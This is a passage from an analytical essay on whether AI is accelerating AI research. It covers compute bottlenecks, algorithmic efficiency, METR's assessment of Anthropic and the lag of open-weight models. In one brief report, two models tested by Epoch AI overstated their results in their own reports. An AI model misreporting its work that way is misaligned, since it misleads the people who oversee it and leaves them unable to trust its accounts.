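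Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's result with 2.3 times less compute on average (plausible range 1.2 to 4.4). Among leading models, this advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the world's supply of AI chips doubles about every seven months. If the trend continued and applied to large experiments, a company would soon gain more from better judgment than from new chips.

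There are reasons to doubt that it would apply. The problems had quick feedback and easily checked answers. The measure of compute also gives a model credit for reaching the expert's score sooner, but not for exceeding it. The models' final scores, regardless of how much compute they used, have doubled only about every 15 months and show no acceleration. The saving is also in time on one chip. Jaffe and Sherburn warn against treating time and number of chips as interchangeable, because a researcher who learns from each result before choosing the next experiment can't always finish as quickly by using more chips.

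More effort doesn't always help either. Cunningham and colleagues report a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but nearly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars per run. That money paid for both chips and the agents, so the agents seem to have run short of good ideas before they ran short of chips for experiments.

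Davidson guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, largely because, after talking to AI researchers, he finds a ceiling below about 30 implausible. A value in that range would barely affect the early stages of a runaway but would slow the later ones. He puts the chance of a very large runaway, despite any shortage of chips, at 10 to 40 percent. He defines this as improvements equivalent to a 100,000-fold increase in training compute in under a year, with no new hardware.

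### Improvements that work only at large scale

Perhaps AI researchers could avoid large experiments altogether by testing ideas on small models and predicting how they would perform on big ones. This would work only if ideas that help big models also help small ones.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the most important algorithmic improvements may not show their benefits in small models. They began with an earlier estimate that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the gain came from, they took small models and removed one improvement at a time. Together, the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain. Adding published estimates for those they couldn't test brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

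They then compared how different designs improve as training compute grows. Before 2017, the leading design for language was the LSTM, which processes text one piece after another. Almost all current language models use a newer design, the transformer. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If the gap keeps widening at the same rate, an LSTM would need about 350 times as much compute to match a transformer trained at 2023 compute levels.

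A second large gain came from correcting a mistake. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI advised developers with more compute to use most of it for larger networks and comparatively little for more data. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that the two should grow equally. The correction hardly mattered at the sizes the first group had tested, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2023 it gave a 3.7-fold gain.

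These two changes account for 88 percent of the explained efficiency doublings at 2023 compute levels. Everything else improved efficiency by a factor of about 2.6. Efficiency rose about 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and about 2.1-fold a year for large ones. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a higher rate at the frontier, 2.5-fold a year. Over eleven years, even the 2.1-fold rate compounds to a gain of more than 3,000-fold, compared with less than 100-fold for small runs.

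The same published method can help a large company far more than a small group. Researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017 and anyone could use it, but it cut the compute needed to train tiny models by a factor of perhaps eight, and the compute the biggest developers needed by a factor in the hundreds.

The finding also weakens Davidson's point that progress continued while near-frontier experiments became scarcer. Suppose a company stops inventing anything and trains the same kind of transformer with more compute every year. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM would keep rising, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, even though it would be no more efficient than last year's transformer. If some past progress was of this kind, it would end when the supply of chips stopped growing, and estimates of r that count it as a return to research are too high.

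Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, but any quality above the amount of compute adds nothing. With 100 units of compute, improving the algorithms from 50 to 100 doubles capability, and improving them from 100 to 1,000 has no effect. A huge number of AI researchers could then invent excellent algorithms that nobody had enough chips to use.

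They doubt that reality is this strict. Companies may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply stopped growing, companies would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do. We can't tell from past progress how many such algorithms there are.

The figures for large models also extrapolate a long way, from LSTM experiments that used less than 10^17 calculations to training runs about 100,000 times as large. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects to this extrapolation and suggests that better training data may explain much of the progress instead. In the year before the article appeared in February 2026, models improved without much growth in training compute. Better data would explain this more easily than improvements that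 need scale. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test the effects of data or of the training that teaches models to reason.

The evidence is mixed on whether small experiments can predict what will work at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage using models with fewer than 30 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. They tested several sizes and compared the trends, and AI researchers could do the same with new ideas. But Gundlach and colleagues already knew which design had won. The OpenAI researchers of 2020 also extrapolated from small models, and they got the answer wrong partly because the models were so small. A company with few chips could therefore find some improvements that matter at large scale, but it would have trouble knowing which of its predictions to trust.

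### Experiments that could settle the question

Epoch AI has argued that researchers should run experiments, because more theory and more statistics from company records will add little. It proposes giving researchers different, randomly chosen amounts of compute and comparing how many useful improvements they find. In Whitfill and Wu's data, the companies that bought the most chips may have differed in other ways too, a problem that random assignment would remove.

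Another proposal is to test how often algorithms that work well in small training runs also work in large ones. If they nearly always do, a shortage of chips would matter much less. A third proposal is to vary the training data and the algorithms separately to measure how much each contributes. Epoch AI would also like someone to repeat the comparison of old and new designs with much more compute. Only a few companies could do this at full scale, because testing an idea on a frontier model means training one.

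Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the number of researchers as well as the compute, and using AI agents instead of people to reduce the cost. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey would be easy to run but probably couldn't reveal a ceiling, since the formula predicts nearly the same gain from doubling the researchers with or without one. AI agents allow a much stronger test, in which one team has a hundred times as many equally capable agents as another but the same chips for experiments. With equal weights, the larger team should progress about 10 times as fast if ρ is 0, 6 times as fast if it is −0.2, and just over 3 times as fast if it is −0.5.

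## How strong is the feedback loop in 2026?

Until someone runs such experiments, estimates of the loop's strength have to come from the records of the companies running it. Outsiders rarely see those records. The main exception is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. It had access to Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. METR took no payment and didn't try out the unreleased models itself.

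Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The conclusion covers only tasks with a clear goal and a result that a program or another AI model can grade. Readers can't fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

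### What sped up

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's version includes models it hasn't released. METR estimates that these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, quotes a passage that describes this speedup as Anthropic making about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

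The real uncertainty is wider than that interval because, as Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Such an index also needs an assumption about how difficulty is spread across its tasks, because nobody can directly measure how much harder one test is than another. Other assumptions give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thinks most of them fit the data about equally well. The best models now score nearly perfectly on many of the tests, which leaves little room to show further gains. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

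The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's two explanations for the gap. The scores of earlier Anthropic models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's scores are the better guide.

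Anthropic's progress could also have jumped once and then returned to its old pace. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first in a family of models larger than Opus, previously its largest. A one-off gain from a larger model would be little reason to suspect a feedback loop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks this reading is defensible for the released models alone, but not once the unreleased ones are added, which continue along the steeper line. The LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI model redraw METR's graph and found that the points also fit a milder version, with a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace.

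OpenAI's records show an acceleration in a different measure, pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next fragment of text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. OpenAI published a history of its models' loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22, 2026. METR calculated, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025.

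Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. Under these laws, each tenfold increase in training compute cuts the loss by about the same percentage, so steady growth in compute lowers the loss by smaller and smaller amounts. Better algorithms, better data or an unusually large increase in compute could each have made the loss fall faster, and we can't tell them apart from the loss figures alone. A sevenfold faster fall in loss also doesn't mean that models became useful seven times as fast, since nobody has a reliable way to convert loss into research ability. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, so the company apparently doesn't think this has started.

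### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Faster progress is evidence of a feedback loop only if AI is causing it. METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration by October 2026, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR gives other factors a larger role for late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

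Sceptics think Anthropic's faster progress since late 2025 could be a one-time gain from reasoning models, with no feedback loop. These models are trained on long problems and rewarded for correct answers. OpenAI introduced its own in 2024, and its index scores began to rise about twice as fast that year, when AI agents weren't yet good enough to have caused the acceleration. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up in 2024 but did so by a similar amount in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asks why this shouldn't be the same gain arriving a year later. The industry's leading models aren't improving four times as fast as they did before 2024, as they should be if AI assistance had doubled the pace a second time.

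This explanation fits when Anthropic's progress sped up and by how much, and it fits METR's lower figure for all developers. METR's judgement that AI has since become the main cause depends heavily on evidence the public can't see. But late adoption of reasoning training wouldn't explain OpenAI's pretraining loss, because reasoning training comes after pretraining and OpenAI adopted it in 2024. If progress at either company sped up again with no new training method to explain it, nostalgebraist's explanation would become much harder to defend.

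Karthik Tadepalli accepts that AI has sped up research at Anthropic but thinks METR gives it too much of the credit. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute that trains the models. It did not rule out faster growth in the compute that Anthropic uses for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

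software progress = constant × (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI makes researchers four times as productive and the number of chips stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. But researchers who can prepare four times as many experiments can also use four times as many chips. If the company can get the extra chips at the usual price, the formula implies that it should buy them, and progress then becomes 4^0.55 × 4^0.45 = 4 times as fast. Measured in doublings, labour accounts for 55 percent of that gain and compute for 45 percent. The same split divides the 80 percent of the acceleration that METR credits to AI into 44 percent from AI and 36 percent from research compute.

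METR's interviews offer some support. One researcher said that coding a single test once took up to two days, so staff left some ideas untested. With AI's help, they now test far more of them, which requires more compute.

However, Tadepalli's figures describe what a sensible company would do, and nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it did so. If extra chips are expensive, or have to be taken from serving customers, research compute grows less and AI explains more of the acceleration. Public spending figures don't show how much research compute grew. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, but that total includes the chips that serve customers. Research compute could explain an acceleration only if it grew faster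 than before, because steady fourfold growth would also have contributed to the earlier, slower trend.

Both attributions could be defensible, since Anthropic would have bought the additional chips because AI made them more useful. The difference matters if the supply of chips stops growing, because in Tadepalli's account much of the acceleration would then disappear. This is also why Tadepalli favours rules that restrict research compute.

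### How much faster researchers work

The strength of the loop depends on how much AI multiplies research labour, which is hard to measure. Code is the easiest output to count. Anthropic reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. These figures rose to over 90 percent in September and over 45 times in the third quarter, according to an October securities filing. Anthropic wrote that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware noted that the June figures were unaudited and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

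Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, estimated how much research output rises when researchers produce eight times as much code. Kwa (2026) assumes that they used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest model, research output then rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. This result hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other research work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers must be getting code so quickly that they can spend most of their time on other things. If it is a good substitute, they must be spending much more time on code, so their output per hour of coding has risen less than eightfold. When total code output has risen about eightfold, these differences in coding speed nearly cancel out the effect of substitutability on research output.

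The bigger problem is that a line of AI-written code may be worth less than a line written by a person. In an early-2025 experiment, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, although the estimate is very uncertain. Correcting for the extra lines lowers Kwa's multiplier to about 2. Researchers also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered to write themselves, such as a web page for viewing an experiment's progress. Kwa settles on about 2.5 and notes that some colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis.

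The later 45-fold figure can't support a similar estimate. Kwa's simplest model would give a multiplier of 6.7, but the effects no longer cancel out. The multiplier could be anything from less than 4 to about 12 over the range of substitution Kwa considers.

Another approach is to ask the researchers. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. By October, employees who answered informal polls with emoji reactions estimated that AI sped up their own work about 12-fold on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

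People can easily answer such a question without thinking about what it means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets it strictly: AI would have to be as useful as giving every technical employee four hours for each hour they now work, including for meetings and thinking. According to the article, this is very unlikely for the AI of April 2026. People also tend to report larger gains in speed than in value. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported a 3x increase in speed but only a 1.4x to 2x increase in the value of their work.

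People can even be wrong about whether AI helps at all. In METR's experiment from early 2025, experienced programmers took about 20 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. METR began a larger experiment with newer tools that August. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that it failed because many developers refused to take part if they would have to do some of the work without AI. Those who stayed were probably the ones who gained least from AI, so the most reliable way to measure the speed-up stopped working just as the speed-up became large enough to matter.

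### Can AI choose what to try next?

AI could make researchers much faster without being able to replace them. A stronger feedback loop requires AI to also decide which ideas to pursue. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models.

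The rise is steep, but doing a quarter of the work may not produce a quarter of the progress. If AI did that 26 percent instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speed-up to a factor of about 1.35. The real speed-up could be larger, because AI also speeds up the work that people lead, or smaller, because people may have kept the decisions that matter most.

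Anthropic tested such decisions more directly. It found 129 moments in which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour, gave various models the record up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's idea in 51 percent of cases in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's in 64 percent in April 2026. These results suggest that Claude has improved at such decisions, but they don't show that it has better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong.

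In another of the company's experiments, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible scores in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, although people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. Claude Opus 5.5's lead over human experts in *TasteVal* also came from problems with quick feedback and clear scores.

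Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published on October 7, 2026, describes a harder test. Two models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, even though they had already seen the method.

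This is only one method, and companies have already released better models than the two that failed. But inventing a training method is much closer than speeding up existing code to the work that produces gains in algorithmic efficiency. According to Chan and Huamani, METR similarly found inside Anthropic that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

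How much this failure matters depends on where progress comes from. Anthropic argues that major new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it, which it says Claude already does well. If so, the loop can be strong even if AI has few original ideas. But Gundlach and colleagues, in their history of algorithmic efficiency, found that two changes, the transformer and the corrected balance of model size and data, explained most of the gains they could trace. AI that made only small improvements would have missed both. Their history ends in 2023, so it may not describe the methods companies use now.

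### Cotra's extrapolation

The day after METR's report, Ajeya Cotra published the most alarming reading of it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubled pace of progress to the amount by which AI must have multiplied research labour:

1. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms. If training compute didn't grow faster, algorithms must have improved more than twice as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.
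2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important and only labour has changed, labour must have risen by the square of that range, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes more and more labour. After several months, the multiplier may need to be about 10.

A multiplier of 10 means that researchers get ten days' work done each day. This is a bigger gain than replacing each researcher with a team of ten, because teams waste effort on coordination.

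Cotra notes that this is close to the 12-fold speed-up in the staff polls, but such polls are so poor that the agreement is only weak support. Step 2 also assumes that Anthropic did not increase its experimental compute any faster than before, which Tadepalli disputes. If labour and experimental compute had risen together, 2 to 3 times as much of each would have been enough to produce the overall progress METR estimates. Cotra's tenfold figure would then be several times too high, even if METR's estimate were exactly right.

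If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. This assumes that each gain in capability speeds researchers up further, by enough to overcome both the growing difficulty of finding ideas and any shortage of chips. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, so this could happen. But a single doubling of the pace can't establish that the acceleration compounds, which a forecast of a runaway depends on. METR's main analysis compares a slower trend before October 2025 with a faster one afterwards. That pattern would fit either a lasting step up to a higher speed or the first year of a runaway. To distinguish them, we would need to see the faster trend speed up again.

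The extrapolation is still worth taking seriously because people who had studied the question closely underestimated the first doubling and could underestimate the next. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration.

### Has the acceleration become self-sustaining?

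Cunningham and colleagues estimate that in September 2026 the loop was still too weak for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers. They calculate that a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent to sustain that acceleration. From the productivity gains that AI engineers report, they estimate that the actual figure has averaged about 9 percent since coding agents arrived.

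These percentages compound, so the gap between them grows with each point. Over ten points, a 9 percent gain per point makes research about 2.4 times as productive, while a 15 percent gain makes it about four times as productive.

The 9 percent figure depends on the same uncertain reports of researcher productivity. The table shows what three estimates of the labour multiplier would imply if models had gained 16 points since coding agents arrived. The 16 points is an invented number, used only for illustration.

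| Estimate of the multiplier | Gain in research productivity per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 (Kwa) | about 6 percent |
| 4 (median in Anthropic's March poll) | about 9 percent |
| 10 (Cotra) | just over 15 percent |

This comparison is crude because the estimates refer to different months. Models had gained more points by the time of Cotra's estimate, which would lower the last figure. But whether the loop has crossed the threshold could depend on whose guess about researcher productivity is right. Cunningham and colleagues also believe the loop is getting stronger, in which case an average since coding agents arrived understates its current strength. They don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

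METR's finding does not show that the threshold has been crossed. Anthropic was hiring and buying far more compute throughout the period, and a self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue without either. A loop that is too weak to run away can still double the pace of progress while a company keeps adding people and chips. If the company stopped adding them, progress would continue for a time at close to the new pace and then slow down.

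The condition has therefore probably not been met as of December 2026. The only published calibration puts the loop below the threshold, AI still performs poorly when it has to invent a new training method, and no company has shown that its progress would keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips. But the data are poor, and the loop seems to be strengthening. The best evidence is in the companies' records, so the loop could cross the threshold months before outsiders could tell.

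## How much of the knowledge behind leading AI is already public?

Companies keep private the records that would show how strong the self-improvement loop is, but much of what they know about building models is public. In December 2026, anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scores about as well on general benchmarks as the best closed model from three months earlier. A closed model is one whose weights stay on the developer's servers. It is harder to tell how much outsiders know about building the next model.

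### What an outsider can read and download

Model designs are the most public part of this knowledge. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes ten designs from January and February 2026 alone, including models from Ant Group in China, Arcee AI in the United States and Cohere in Canada. A developer can hardly hide the design of an open-weight model, because nobody could run the model without it.

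Developers also describe what they changed. For Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, the published list includes a new procedure for adjusting the weights, a way to relate distant pieces of text that uses less computation, and a new mixture-of-experts layout. Older foundations, such as the transformer and the corrected balance between model size and training data, are public too.

Some of this knowledge was once secret. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, recalls that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew about the corrected balance before DeepMind published it. OpenAI also kept quiet about training models to reason through long problems, apparently because it mistakenly believed its competitors already knew how. Both methods are now public, and outsiders can learn a good deal from open-weight models about how developers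 use these methods.

Working code for small models is easy to find. NanoGPT, the small language model that METR's agents tried to speed up, has a public contest in which volunteers submit faster training code and a maintainer decides what to accept. From interviews with contributors, METR estimated that each 1 percent speed-up costs about $2,500 of human labour. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithms for models of this size improved 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, measured by the training time needed to match GPT-2.

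A few developers publish nearly everything. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, released its OLMo 3 models with their training data and code. Anyone with enough chips can rebuild them, but they are not among the most capable models.

### What stays private

Developers of open-weight models usually don't disclose which texts they trained on, in what proportions, or how they filtered or rewrote them. Leading companies also keep their training environments private. These are simulated tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program, that a model attempts repeatedly while software grades the results. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and environments, according to Epoch AI.

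Companies rarely publish their failed experiments. Since experiments seem to use most of a leading company's research compute, a paper that describes only the final recipe leaves out most of what the company paid to learn. A reader can copy the recipe without these results, but improving on it costs more because the reader will repeat some of the failed experiments.

Another advantage closed companies have is that they can train a model directly on feedback from the people using it. Reading a company's papers or downloading its model doesn't give anyone else access to those users or their feedback. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) names this as the first clear technical area in which closed companies could dominate.

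Shlegeris doesn't think the secrecy of data mixtures matters much, but Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives a reason to doubt this. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier. Yet their designs are not very different. Ho suspects that better data explains most of the gap, and that methods that help more at large scale explain some of the rest. If so, the published model designs have changed less than the data that companies keep secret.

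### How fast does efficiency grow?

The older figure usually cited is threefold a year. It comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of language models from 2012 to 2023, and it covers only pretraining compute. In February 2026, Ho's best guess for all training compute, including the later stages that teach a model to reason and carry out tasks, was tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of twofold to fiftyfold.

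If a training run needs 10,000 chips today, getting the same result in two years would take about 1,100 chips at the lower rate and 100 at the higher one.

Several other estimates fall near the lower rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that imply the compute requirement halves every six to eight months, though they don't all measure the same thing. One comes from the 2024 pretraining study, one is a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one is inferred from the falling price of using open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Parker Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold a year for the whole training process, which Ho's tenfold guess also covers, so differences in what the estimates count don't fully explain the spread.

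Data are limited because outsiders often don't know how much compute a closed model took to train, and most benchmarks become too easy for new models within a few years. One method picks a level of capability and tracks the least compute used to reach it, but each trend depends on only a few models, and some have given absurd rates such as 30,000-fold a year. The other method fits a formula to many models at once. Ho's 2024 study did this and assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could make the estimated rate as much as nine times slower.

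The rate may be much higher for a group trying to reach a level that another group has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, fitted a trend to the models from 2023 to 2025 that matched a given score with the least training compute, and found that the compute needed fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. This is a poor guide to how fast the most capable models improve, because a follower knows what is possible and can learn from the leader's published work and even from the leader's model.

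### How far behind are open-weight models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well to the day the open model's weights became public. The scores come from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts older and newer models on a common scale.

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Days behind at release |
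|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | summer 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | November 4, 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 1, 2026 | 175 |

The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. By December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Part of Kimi's lag came from Moonshot's release schedule. The company began selling access to the model on October 23 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*) and released the weights twelve days later.

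Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity. Barry compared models for Epoch AI in October 2026, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), GPT-5.4 from March scored 157, GPT-5.5 from April scored 162, and the two best closed models in October scored 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests, and the comparison predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

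The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July that the gap between open-weight models and the most advanced models depends on the kind of task. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an earlier GLM model was about four months behind on 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. It was nearly seven months behind in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because that test used fewer simulated networks. Overall, AISI put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for most of 2025.

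All of these figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. That could take longer, particularly if the leader's AI is speeding up its research. A lag of the same length is also a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. If models now improve twice as fast as they did in early 2025, as METR estimates for Anthropic, a three-month lag today is as large a gap as a six-month lag was then.

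The figures also leave out models that companies have built but not released. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before the public saw it. Shlegeris thinks competition has since made such delays much shorter.

### Why a short lag doesn't prove that methods are public

A developer can reproduce some of a secret method's results without learning the method, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the abilities of Google's BERT model with about 3 percent of the computation used to train BERT. Distillation requires only the stronger model's answers, which a company gives to every paying customer.

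Sources disagree about how much Chinese developers rely on distillation. Moonshot attributes K3's gains to its own design work. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* concludes from the model's quality that distillation from American models contributed at most a relatively small part. In the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, She Zongming (佘宗明, 2026) adds that K3.1 Pro improved even after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. This is some evidence against heavy reliance on distillation, but the defences may not have worked well, and Moonshot could have used answers collected earlier. Shlegeris thinks open-weight developers probably did distil substantially, so their algorithms are further behind than their scores suggest.

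Independent discovery also shortens the lag. OpenAI had its reasoning method in some form by November 2023 and released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 about four months later, at least fourteen months after OpenAI first had the method. The release of o1 showed other developers that the approach worked, which made it much less risky for them to spend money looking for it.

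Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks. Open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private questions. Tuning is a natural explanation for the difference, although the private tests may also measure different skills. In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its staff's work. The closed models were strongest on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while the open-weight models struggled even with these.

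The choice of tests also matters because closed models tend to be first to handle a new kind of work. Open models then match them on it while the closed ones move on to newer work, a pattern Interconnects calls "perpetual catch-up". A benchmark that covers only the older work will make the gap between them look smaller than it is.

### What are the secrets worth?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks unpublished algorithmic advances are very valuable. His 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* predicted that within a few years algorithmic breakthroughs would matter more than a cluster of chips 10 or 100 times as large. He assumed that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold, or half an order of magnitude, each year. At that rate, a two-year lead in algorithms is equivalent to ten times the compute, and a four-year lead to a hundred times.

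Aschenbrenner argued that open models were good in 2024 because companies had published nearly everything until a couple of years earlier. He said they had since stopped, and that academics contributed little at the frontier. He also thought existing methods would soon run out of good training data, so further progress would depend on new ideas developed in secret. He expected leading American companies to then pull far ahead of Chinese companies and open models, unless their secrets leaked.

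Shlegeris, by contrast, doubts that AI companies have "that much secret sauce". He guesses that working inside one is about as informative as seeing public and semi-public information 2.5 months early. But he was asking what would help someone make AI safer, and some of what he counts, such as how a company handles safety problems, would not help a rival build a better model, so his figure does not estimate how far ahead a company's methods are. His argument about methods relies mainly on the fact that open-weight models lag only a short time behind, even though they have less compute and worse data.

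The lag has not grown as Aschenbrenner expected. Llama 3.1 came out a month after his essays and was 71 days behind. More than two years later, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release. Even Amazon's six months is much shorter than a lead of two to four years.

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Suppose a follower knows every method the leader uses but has a tenth of its compute. If the leader's training compute grows fourfold a year and its efficiency threefold, the combined gain is 12-fold a year, and the follower is about 11 months behind. If efficiency grows tenfold instead, the combined gain is 40-fold a year and the lag is about seven and a half months. If the leader also had secret methods worth another factor of ten, the lags would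 double to about 22 and 15 months.

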